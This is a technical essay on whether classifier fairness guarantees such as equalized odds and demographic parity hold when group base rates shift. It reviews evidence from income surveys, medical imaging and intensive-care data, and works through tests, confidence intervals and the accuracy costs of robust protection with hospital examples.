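The invariance of equalized odds, the corner formula for acceptance rates and the estimates of new base rates all require that a group's positives and negatives each keep the same feature distribution when the group's base rate changes. If they don't, the old TPR and FPR are no longer correct, and neither is anything computed from them.

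The guarantees still hold under some changes in the features. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) points out that a base rate can be estimated as long as the score computed from the features keeps its distribution within each label. If patients in one group become taller but the classifier ignores height, the guarantees are unaffected. For equalized odds, only the shares of positives and negatives above the threshold have to stay the same.

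### When the assumption is plausible

According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), the assumption is particularly appropriate where a person's class causes their features, as a disease causes its symptoms. With income, the features help to cause the class, because education and occupation affect what people earn. If more members of a group finish university, their features change first and their incomes change as a result.

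Asiaee and Aryan give indicators of creditworthiness among people who default as an example of a stable relationship. That seems reasonable for missed payments, which are often an early symptom of the trouble that leads to default, but less so for low income, which is a cause of default.

The assumption can fail even for a disease. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which clinicians measure patients' temperatures at some sites, while other sites rely on what patients report. Two people with the same flu can then have different recorded temperatures. A hospital can cause the same problem by changing its equipment or record system, even if its patients stay the same.

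People may also respond to the classifier. If a lender favours applicants with low credit-card balances, some people who will later default may pay down their cards just before applying. These negatives then look more like positives, which raises the FPR. Chen and colleagues model a more benign response, in which people just below the threshold improve their features and may actually become better qualified. They treat this as covariate shift because the label depends on the features.

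### A milder form of the disease spreads

A change in the mix of cases is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital's classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, and both base rates are 20%. In group 1, three-quarters of cases are severe and the rest are mild. The classifier flags 90% of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. The mild form then becomes twice as common in group 1, and nothing else changes.

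| | Before | After | After, as label shift within groups would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, group 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TPR, group 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance rate, group 1 | 0.32 | 0.335 | 0.35 |
| TPR gap between groups | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Parity gap between groups | 0 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

The classifier treats both severe and mild cases exactly as before, but it now misses 26% of group 1's patients instead of 20%, which violates an equalized-odds guarantee with a tolerance of 0.05.

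The parity gap, meanwhile, is smaller than predicted. If a group's TPR and FPR change by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, its acceptance rate differs from the prediction by

π_a·ΔTPR + (1 − π_a)·ΔFPR

where π_a is the new base rate. With a base rate of 25%, only a quarter of a change in TPR reaches the acceptance rate, but all of it reaches the equalized-odds gap. Equalized odds is immune to changes in how many positives there are, yet it is the more exposed criterion when the positives themselves change.

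### Incomes across years and states

Chen and colleagues looked for label shift in about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The label was whether a person earned more than $50,000, the groups were men and women, and the ten features included age, education and occupation. They used a statistical test to score how far each variable's distribution had shifted.

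| | Between states | Within states, 2014 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Features | 0.03 to 0.26 for the four that shifted most | Below 0.01 |

Over time, the label shifted at least ten times as much as any feature, but between states some features shifted hundreds of times as much as the label. Assuming that features keep the same distribution within each label and group is therefore more reasonable for a designer who worries about drift in one place than for one who wants to use a classifier somewhere else.

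However, the scores test the assumption only indirectly, because each one covers a single variable, and small changes in several features can together move many people across a threshold. There is also reason to doubt the assumption because the $50,000 cut-off stays fixed while wages rise. The people who newly pass it were earning slightly less before, so they probably look less like typical high earners than the existing positives do. This effect may be small over four years, but it can't be ignored over longer periods. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) puts $50,000 at the 76th percentile of individual incomes in 1994, but about 37% of the people in its 2018 income data earned more than that.

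The label-shift bound of Chen and colleagues overestimated the change in the parity gap over these years but had the right order of magnitude. This is weak support for the assumption, because the bound allows for acceptance rates moving in opposite directions and so is loose enough to hold even if other things changed. Comparing each group's TPR in 2014 and 2018 would have been more informative, but for equal opportunity they measured only the change between states and relied on theory for the change over time.

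Ding and colleagues, who built the datasets that Chen's team used, come closer to that comparison. They trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in acceptance rates between White and Black people hardly changed, and a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in 2014 continued to satisfy it. They report similar results for other prediction tasks and fairness criteria.

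That is hard to reconcile with the growing parity gaps that Chen and colleagues found in some states over the same years. However, one team compared groups by race and the other by sex, and changes in individual states may cancel out nationally. A steady parity gap is not evidence of label shift either, because both base rates could have risen together or very little could have changed.

Both teams found differences between states. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in the others, accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall, and a model with equal acceptance rates in its training state could have unequal rates elsewhere. In their 11-state test, Taturyan and colleagues found differences between states that racial mix alone could not explain.

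### Skin conditions, intensive care and chest X-rays

The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from Schrouff, Harris and colleagues' *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022). They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on about 12,000 cases from a US teledermatology service, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

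Base rates differed, with eczema and psoriasis more common in the US data than in the Colombian data. The photographs also differed significantly between the two countries, even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Part of this difference was in the number of photographs per case. For women over 65 with one kind of benign growth, the median case had three in the US and five in Colombia.

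Schrouff and colleagues' second study used data from one Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days. They trained the model on 80% of 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 patients from two cardiac units. They also adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates between age groups.

| Equalized-odds gap by age | General units | Cardiac units |
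|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | Similar to the cardiac units | 0.05 |
| After adjustment | 0.00001 | 0.16 |

Under label shift within groups, a gap of almost zero in the general units would have stayed almost zero in the cardiac units. Instead, the gap among cardiac patients was three times as large with the adjustment as without it. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

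The problem was less obvious in statistical tests. Treatments and several existing illnesses differed between the units, but after accounting for these, the researchers found no significant change in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. Those tests did not compare patients with the same outcome, so they don't contradict the failure of equalized odds. The likely explanation is that cardiac and general units admit patients for different reasons. The reason for admission influences all the other patient variables, but it was not among the model's inputs.

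Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on one set of chest X-rays and tested them on five others, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured gaps between patient groups in the error most likely to leave a sick patient untreated. If fairness transferred, the models with the smallest gaps on the original set would also have the smallest gaps on the others. This held almost perfectly for detecting fluid around the lungs across age groups, with a correlation of 0.98. But the correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, and positive but weak in three more.

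In one example, a model identified X-rays with no abnormality, so a false positive was a sick patient classified as healthy. The FPR for women was 0.1 percentage points lower than for men in the original hospital's data, but 3.2 points higher in another hospital's data. Between the two, the FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

Different thresholds may explain this apparent violation of the assumption. Yang and colleagues chose a threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which combines the TPR and the positive predictive value. The share of X-rays with no abnormality was 10% in the first dataset and 40% in the second. A higher base rate usually lowers the threshold with the best F1 score, and that would raise both groups' FPRs even if the distribution of images within each label and group had not changed. The study is good evidence that fairness in one hospital is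 a poor guide to fairness in another under realistic use, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

It suggests choosing the model whose internal representation carries the least information about patients' demographics. Across 42 test settings, this led to smaller fairness gaps in new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original hospitals.

### Credit and job applications

Recent studies outside medicine are less informative about the assumption. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the equal-opportunity gap by race (the difference in TPR) varied between about 0.01 and 0.08 across test years, while the parity gap varied only between 0.01 and 0.03. Under label shift within groups, the equal-opportunity gap would instead stay constant while the parity gap changed. However, the largest changes coincided with a simulated recession,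 so they may reflect the simulation more than real borrowers.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency using data that capture real changes over time but lack true labels. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's chances would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so more than half of the improvement could be due to tougher competition. The rest could come from fairer decisions or from a change in who applied. Telling these apart would require TPRs, which can't be computed without knowing which applicants were suitable.

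### Why resampled benchmarks can't settle the question

Many experiments on changing base rates start with Adult or COMPAS and delete records until each group has the desired share of positives. As in the test by Parikh and colleagues, random deletion within each label and group builds the stability assumption into the data. These experiments can show how much data a method needs or how much accuracy it loses, but not whether real base rates change in this way. Similarly, González and colleagues note that researchers have tested methods for estimating base rates mostly under label shift, an assumption that guarantees several of them work.

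In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) deleted positive and negative examples from the disadvantaged group in the training data at 100 combinations of rates, then tested each classifier on the original test data. Many fair methods became much less accurate and less fair, but a few remained stable, including one that reweights the training examples.

These failures are consistent with the invariance theorem. Deletion changes only base rates, but the theorem applies only to a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on its training data. The methods that failed must not have achieved this, or must have achieved it only on a small sample, as is likely when nine out of ten positives are missing. Sharma and colleagues accept that artificial deletion and relabelling cannot recreate the biases of real data.

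Adult has other problems too. Ding and colleagues traced it to a 1994 survey and found that its $50,000 cut-off was at the 88th percentile of incomes for Black people and the 89th for women. Positives are therefore scarce in the groups whose TPR matters most, which makes estimates of that TPR imprecise. The replacement datasets from Ding and colleagues cover 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, with true labels throughout. Researchers can use them to freeze a classifier and its thresholds in one year and measure each group's TPR and FPR in the next, a test that resampling cannot replace.

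### When the recorded rate moves and the true rate does not

A hospital has only recorded diagnoses, which may be wrong. Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, distinguish the true label from the recorded one. In their model, some positives in a disadvantaged group are recorded as negatives, and in one version some negatives in the advantaged group are also recorded as positives. If the rate of these errors changes, the recorded base rate will change even if the true one stays the same.

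Suppose 30% of a group has a disease, and the classifier's true TPR and FPR are 0.80 and 0.20. Doctors miss 10% of cases before a clinic closes and a random 30% afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recorded base rate | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| TPR according to the records | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR according to the records | 0.22 | 0.27 |

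An auditor who trusts the records will wrongly conclude that the disease has become rarer and that the classifier now flags more healthy people. The extra people it flags are patients whom doctors missed and the records list as healthy. If the auditor adjusts the threshold to bring the FPR back down, the classifier will miss more of the group's patients too.

The unchanged acceptance rate reveals the mistake, because a real fall in the base rate would have lowered it by more than three percentage points. When the records and an estimate from new people's features give different base rates, a change in labelling is one possible cause and worth investigating before anyone adjusts the classifier.

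Brown and Dai tested logistic regression and five fairness methods on synthetic data and on the Adult dataset, varying the true base rates and the rates of mislabelling. Most combinations still worked well. The two notable exceptions occurred on the synthetic data when labels were wrong in both groups. When trained on such labels, one method that adjusts finished predictions learned a very different rule. Another method, which reweights training data, could appear unfair when judged against those labels even though it was fair by the true ones.

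The experiments offer limited reassurance because they flipped labels at random within each group, while doctors are more likely to miss mild or unusual cases. When doctors miss those cases, the patients recorded as positive are no longer typical of everyone who has the condition, so the TPR in the records is also wrong. The synthetic data were also easy to classify, since the average scores of positives and negatives were three standard deviations apart.

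### Tests that need no new labels

New people's features are usually known long before their outcomes, so a test based on features alone would be very convenient. The detection method of Lipton and colleagues compares a classifier's predictions on old and new people. A difference means that the base rate has changed, but only if the distribution of features within each label has not. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the same condition for attributing a change in features to a change in labels. Methods of this kind therefore assume that features keep the same distribution within each label rather than test it.

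Vaz and colleagues propose a way to test this assumption. If it holds, the scores of new people in a group must be a mixture of the old positives' scores and the old negatives' scores, in some proportion. If no proportion fits, the assumption is false. The designer needs the full range of scores, because with only yes-or-no decisions, any acceptance rate between the old FPR and the old TPR fits some base rate.

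Passing the test is only weak evidence that features kept the same distribution within each label and group, even with unlimited data. In the hospital example, suppose the TPR in group 1 fell from 0.80 to 0.74 because one in ten of the group's positives now has features typical of negatives. The true base rate is 25%, but only 22.5% of the group looks positive. Ordinary label shift to a base rate of 22.5% would produce exactly the same distribution of features, so no test without labels can tell the two cases apart. The hospital would underestimate how common the disease is and would not know that equalized odds had failed.

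### Tests with new labels

With some labelled cases from the new population, the designer can compare like with like. The procedure of Schrouff and colleagues starts from a diagram of which variables cause which, and then checks each variable in turn:

1. Train a model to tell old cases from new ones using only the variable's causes.
2. Use that model to reweight the cases, so that the causes have the same distribution in both datasets.
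3. Compare the variable's weighted average in the old and new data, over many random resamples.
4. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, conclude that the variable has changed in a way that its causes do not account for.

When label and group cause the features, as with a skin disease, applying this procedure to the features directly tests for label shift within groups. Photographs have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers used a trained model's predictions as a summary. When they compared random halves of the same data, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. The procedure also correctly identified shifts they had deliberately introduced.

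A designer who cares only about fairness can take the simpler step of remeasuring each group's TPR and FPR at the thresholds in use, but this requires many labeled cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in TPR from 0.80 to 0.74 at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 770 positives from group 1 in each period. At a base rate of 25%, it needs labels for roughly 3,100 new people in that group alone.

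With fewer cases, a test will often miss a change large enough to matter. Schrouff and colleagues therefore treat their procedure as a way to expose problems, not to certify that a relationship is stable. A confidence interval for the change in each rate is more useful. If the interval for group 1's TPR runs from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.02, the designer can't promise an equalized-odds gap below 0.05, even though the change isn't statistically significant.

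The labels must also cover people the classifier rejected, or the TPR can't be calculated. A hospital can examine a random sample of patients it did not flag. A lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default and wait to see whether they repay.

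## How wide the interval should be and what protection costs

Even if features keep the same distribution within each label and group, the designer still has to choose an interval, because Chen and colleagues take the limit on each group's movement as given. The running example lets each base rate rise or fall by 0.10, and its guarantees depend on that number. The guarantee may fail if the interval is too narrow, and an interval that is too wide lowers accuracy to guard against changes that won't happen.

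### Past variation and expert forecasts

An obvious starting point for the interval is the range of past base rates. Suppose a hospital has a group's disease rate for each of the last n years, and next year's rate is equally likely to take any rank among them. The chance that it falls outside the historical range is then 2/(n + 1), which is one in three with five years of records and one in twenty with 39. A rising or falling trend increases that chance, so a hospital with a short record should set an interval wider than its historical range.

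The width also depends on how long the classifier will run. If yearly changes are independent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the total change over four years has a standard deviation of 10 points.

The past variation must also come from a comparable setting. In the medical-expenditure surveys that Biswas and Mukherjee used, each group's base rate changed by less than one point in a year. In their COMPAS data, the recorded rate among white defendants rose by 31 points in a year, so an interval of ±10 points would not have covered it.

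Experts can supply a range when records are short or conditions have changed. *A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* (2013) criticises robust optimisation in general for requiring the user to specify the uncertainty set precisely before solving the problem. An epidemiologist may be confident that a rate will stay near 25% but have no particular reason to set the limit at 35% rather than 38%. The designer can at least check how often the expert's earlier ranges contained the true rate and calculate how much the answer changes when the limit moves.

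### Confidence regions from unlabelled data

Once new people arrive, the designer can estimate the base rates from their features and use the margin of error as the interval. Asiaee and Aryan bound the error in an estimated parity gap by a sum over groups of terms proportional to

1/(κ·√m_a) + 1/√n_a

where m_a is the number of new unlabelled people in the group, n_a the number of old labelled ones, and κ a lower limit on J. More unlabelled data can't remove the second term, which comes from uncertainty about the old TPR and FPR. The bound also contains unspecified constants, so it tells the designer how fast the error shrinks but does not provide an interval.

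Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, published in September, calculate one that is valid at any sample size. Their target is the set of label-shift weights, each of which is a label's new frequency divided by its old one. Let C be the confusion matrix, with each entry now a share of all the old data, and q the list of prediction frequencies among new people. Under label shift, the weights ω satisfy

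C·ω = q

Instead of inverting the matrix, Li and colleagues take three steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and q, with error probabilities that add up to the total the user will accept.
2. Keep every list of non-negative weights that satisfies C_upper·ω ≥ q_lower and C_lower·ω ≤ q_upper. They prove that these are exactly the weights that some C and q within the intervals could produce.
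3. Find the smallest and largest value of each weight in that region by linear programming.

An earlier method applied Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, to the intervals. The result is too wide because the calculation can use an entry's upper limit in one step and its lower limit in another. In a two-label example from the paper, elimination gives a lower limit of 0.111 for one weight, which no single matrix within the intervals could produce, while the new method gives 0.118.

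That small gain is typical of yes-or-no labels. In simulations with two labels, the older intervals were about 1.2 times as long as the new ones on average. With 200 labels or more, they were about 1,900 times as long. The new method would therefore help a hospital predicting one disease much less than it helps on problems with many labels.

With two labels, the designer can apply the same principle directly to the formula π = (AR − FPR)/J. The lowest possible base rate combines the lowest acceptance rate with the highest TPR and FPR, and the highest base rate does the opposite. Suppose the classifier in the running example accepts 41% of 1,000 new people in group 0, and the old data contain 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives from that group. For 95% confidence overall, the margins are about ±0.037 for the acceptance rate and ±0.030 for the TPR and FPR, so the limits are

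(0.373 − 0.230) / 0.60 = 0.24

(0.447 − 0.170) / 0.60 = 0.46

This interval is slightly wider than the original forecast of 0.15 to 0.35. A standard large-sample approximation would give a narrower interval, 0.29 to 0.41, because it doesn't assume all three estimates are wrong in the most damaging direction at once. The designer can also combine the first interval with the forecast. If both are right, the base rate lies between 0.24 and 0.35.

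Other intervals come with slightly different guarantees. Vaz and colleagues propose an estimator that gives confidence intervals and can use any available labels from the new population. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, asks whether users should distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals. A confidence interval is for the underlying base rate, and a prediction interval is for the share of positives in a particular batch of people. Even if the underlying rate is known to be 35%, the share among the next 200 patients can easily be 29% or 41%. A hospital that will be audited on those 200 patients has to allow for this extra variation.

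### More data can make a wrong interval worse

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the label shift assumption fails. On synthetic data with five labels, they used their regions to build prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. In one version of the data, the distribution of features within each label stayed the same, and in the other it became more spread out.

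| Sample size | Coverage if label shift holds | Coverage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 87.5% |

With little data, the region was wide enough to make up for the error in the assumption. As the sample grew, the region shrank around the wrong weights and coverage fell below 90%. A related pattern appeared in street images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Prediction sets built with the true weights had coverage below 90%, which suggests that more than the label frequencies had changed. Coverage stayed above 90% for sets built from the confidence regions.

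A designer should therefore add an allowance for shifts in the features that does not shrink as the sample grows. The earlier bound with η_0 and η_1 is one way to do this.

### When the true rate falls outside the interval

The parity gap grows gradually if a base rate moves outside its interval. Because acceptance rates are linear in the base rates, the worst gap grows by at most J_a for each unit by which group a's rate passes its limit. In the running example, suppose group 0's rate reaches 0.45, past its limit of 0.35, while group 1's is 0.20. The acceptance rates are then 0.47 and 0.30, so the gap is 0.17 instead of the guaranteed 0.11. A designer can state this slope along with the guarantee, so that users know how much the gap could grow if the forecast is wrong.

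When base rates are low, a shift affects positive predictive value more than acceptance rate. If group 0's base rate falls to 0.10 instead of 0.15, its acceptance rate drops by only 0.03, but its positive predictive value drops from 0.41 to 0.31.

The designer should also count how many intervals have to hold at the same time. Two 95% intervals are guaranteed to both hold only 90% of the time. With ten groups, each interval needs 99.5% confidence to guarantee 95% confidence overall.

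Some robust optimisation methods also control what happens outside the main uncertainty set. *A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* objects that these methods require the user to specify more sets in advance. That is less of a problem here because the slope J_a is already known and describes the damage at any distance.

### Base rates that move together

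The gap reaches its worst value, 0.11, only when the groups' base rates move in opposite directions. If they move together by the same amount, the gap never exceeds 0.01, although each interval is just as wide. The worst-case gap therefore depends on both the shape and the width of the uncertainty set.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose each rate may move by up to w, but the two movements may differ by no more than d. For a classifier with parity at the centre,

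worst gap = w·|J_0 − J_1| + d·(the smaller of J_0 and J_1)

provided d is at most 2w. In the running example this is 0.01 + 0.5·d.

| Largest difference between the two movements | Worst parity gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 (the full rectangle) | 0.11 |

If the designer can tolerate a gap of 0.05 and defend a difference of at most 8 points, the original classifier already passes. A forecast of how far the groups will diverge can therefore be more useful than a tighter forecast for each group. In Biswas and Mukherjee's COMPAS data, the recorded rates rose by 31 and 22 points, a difference of only 9 points.

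The extra limit is easy to use in training. It cuts two corners off the rectangle, leaving six, so the linear program for mixtures of classifiers needs its conditions at six points instead of four. Similarly, when Li and colleagues constructed confidence regions for many labels, the joint region was a small fraction of the box formed by the separate intervals, and using the box made prediction sets larger.

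Groups' base rates may have moved together only because nothing has yet happened to separate them. A recession may affect everyone, but in the opening hospital example, an environmental change raised disease in only one group. A designer who assumes common movement needs both a correlation in past data and a reason to expect it to continue, such as a shared cause.

### What a cap of 0.05 costs

Suppose the designer can't rule out any part of the rectangle and must keep the parity gap at or below 0.05. By the corner formula, the classifier's worst gap is 0.10·(J_0 + J_1) = 0.11. One simple response is to use the classifier's decision for a random 45% of people and reject everyone else, which multiplies both J's by about 0.05/0.11, or 0.45.

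The table gives the result at the training base rates, with group 0 first in each pair. It also includes a second design, which accepts a random 35% of the remaining people instead of rejecting them all.

| | Original | Otherwise reject | Otherwise accept 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.36 and 0.32 | 0.55 and 0.51 |
| FPR | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.28 and 0.28 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 and 0.77 | 0.77 and 0.73 | 0.68 and 0.66 |
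| Acceptance rate | 0.35 in both | 0.16 in both | 0.35 in both |
| Worst parity gap | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first design lowers accuracy by only three or four percentage points, but accuracy doesn't show who is harmed. Among 1,000 people in group 0, the original classifier finds 200 of the 250 positives and wrongly accepts 150 negatives. The protected version finds only 91 positives and wrongly accepts 68 negatives. It misses 109 more sick patients and spares 82 healthy ones an unnecessary follow-up, so total errors rise by only 27.

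In a hospital, then, the change harms the sick in both groups. If acceptance means a prediction that someone will reoffend, the same change spares many people who would not have reoffended but harms the public. The second design finds more positives by flagging more healthy people. Choosing between the designs requires a judgment about which mistake is worse.

These designs are not optimal, because random rejection discards strong and weak cases alike, while a higher threshold would usually reject the weakest cases first. But the identity TPR = FPR + J holds for every design. With J_0 capped at 0.27, a classifier that finds 80% of group 0's positives must accept at least 53% of its negatives.

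The cap also does not determine how the loss is divided between the groups. It requires only that J_0 + J_1 be at most 0.5 if parity holds at the centre. A classifier with J = 0.5 in group 0 and random decisions in group 1 would satisfy it. Minimising total error might produce a similar classifier if group 1 is small, so the designer should also set a minimum J or TPR for each group.

### Choosing the width from the cost

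Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe robust optimisation as a trade-off between performance and robustness. They suggest solving the problem for uncertainty sets of several sizes, then choosing a size from the resulting curve. For the first design above and a cap of 0.05, the curve looks like this.

| Each base rate may move by | Share of people for whom the classifier decides | TPR, groups 0 and 1 |
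|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 100% | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| 0.06 | 76% | 0.61 and 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 0.36 and 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 30% | 0.24 and 0.21 |

Protecting against base-rate shifts of up to about 4.5 points does not lower group 0's TPR, but protecting against larger shifts lowers it steeply at first. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 points reduces the TPR by 12 percentage points, compared with only 3 when the limit rises from 10 to 11. Better evidence about the base rates is therefore most valuable when the interval is already fairly narrow.

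The curve cannot determine how wide the interval should be, because the sacrifice needed to protect against a shift in base rates doesn't indicate how likely that shift is. A designer who picks 4.5 points because that width requires no sacrifice has fitted the forecast to the classifier. The curve is better used to check whether the parity cap requires too large a sacrifice when the interval is wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty. If it does, the tolerance or the criterion should change.

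### Is worst-case design too pessimistic?

*Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) notes that critics find both robust and distributionally robust methods overly conservative. The running example supports this criticism. If every pair of base rates in the rectangle is equally likely, the original classifier's gap averages about 0.037 and is within 0.05 in 70% of cases. The protected classifier guards against the other 30%, but under every condition it misses more than half of the positives it could have found.

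A badly chosen set of shifts can cause part of this pessimism. Taturyan and colleagues, for example, criticise Kullback–Leibler balls for admitting irrelevant shifts. A set that contains only the expected kind of shift is less pessimistic, and limiting how far the groups can diverge reduces the pessimism further.

The worst-case criterion remains somewhat pessimistic even with a well-chosen uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, defend it with findings from psychology and neuroscience that many decision-makers tolerate little ambiguity about probabilities. This explains why a hospital manager might like a guarantee, but it is a weak reason to impose the downsides on patients, who may feel differently.

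A better defence is that a limit on the average gap can fail to protect the people it was meant for. The original classifier already keeps the average gap to at most 0.05. But if the base rates turn out to be 0.35 and 0.20, people in that population face a gap of 0.11, and smaller gaps under other base rates don't help them. A company that sells the classifier to 100 hospitals would see something close to the average gap across them, but about 30 of the hospitals could still be above the limit.

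This defence is convincing when acceptance rates matter most to the people concerned, as they may for jobs or loans. But protecting one criterion against the worst case can do serious harm by other measures. In a disease test, the cap protects equal flagging by missing sick patients, including patients in the disadvantaged group, so the defence is much less convincing there.

There are ways to be less strict without relying on a single average. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) divides the uncertainty set into parts, finds the worst case in each, and weights it by the probability of that part. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the two movements differ by at most 2 points, with a worst gap of 0.02, and a 20% chance that they can fall anywhere in the rectangle. The weighted gap is

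0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.038

This summary is useful, but it still doesn't show the 0.11. The designer could set a separate limit for each case, say 0.05 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for the extreme one. The classifier could then decide for 91% of people, with TPRs of 0.73 and 0.64. That seems more reasonable for a hospital than TPRs of 0.36 and 0.32, if whoever sets the policy accepts a gap of 0.10 in rare conditions.

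A strict enough limit on the average squared gap also guarantees a limit on the worst-case gap. Taturyan and colleagues limit an average squared deviation over group shares and derive from it a limit for every share. A similar argument works for base rates. If the average gives equal weight to every point in the rectangle, the worst gap is at most √7 (about 2.65) times the root-mean-square gap, because the signed gap is linear in the base rates.

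### The information each response requires

Robust training, abstention and later adjustment require different information, so a designer may have little choice among them at first.

| | Before deployment | After deployment | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Labelled data for each group and an interval | None | From the first decision, if the interval holds |
| Abstention, as in Shifty | The same, plus enough held-out data for the test | A fallback when no classifier passes | From the start, by withholding unsafe classifiers |
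| Later adjustment | Labelled data for each group | New people's features and group membership, and permission to treat groups differently | Only after enough new people arrive |

Abstaining does little harm only if the fallback is good. A hospital that returns to doctors' unaided judgment can still be unfair, since doctors' acceptance rates for different groups can also drift apart.

Adjusting the classifier after a shift usually sacrifices less than protecting it in advance, because the adjustment only has to address the shift that occurred, rather than every shift that might occur. A designer who expects to adjust later can therefore use the interval as temporary protection. In the running example, the hospital would start with the protected classifier but still record the original classifier's decision for every patient.

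The hospital can check parity just by counting those recorded decisions. Suppose the original classifier continues to accept about 35% of each group. The table gives the share of people it can decide for while keeping the gap within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| New people per group | Possible gap of the original classifier | Share of people for whom it decides | TPR, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
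| 0 (forecast only) | 0.11 | 45% | 0.36 and 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.096 | 52% | 0.42 and 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 74% | 0.59 and 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.048 | 100% | 0.80 and 0.70 |

Temporary protection would last about 20 weeks with 100 patients per group each week, but almost two years with 20. In the slower case, the hospital should ask whether meeting its parity cap is worth missing so many cases for that long. If the recorded acceptance rates diverge instead, the hospital can reset each group's threshold where the law allows.

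The calculation assumes that the hospital checks only once, at a time chosen in advance, and that base rates settle at their new level. A hospital that checks every month needs wider margins, because each check is another chance of error. It also has to allow for changes in base rates between checks. If each base rate could move by another 2 percentage points before the next check, the possible gap would grow by 0.022, and the hospital would need about 5,800 new people per group, rather than 2,000, before it could use the original classifier for everyone.
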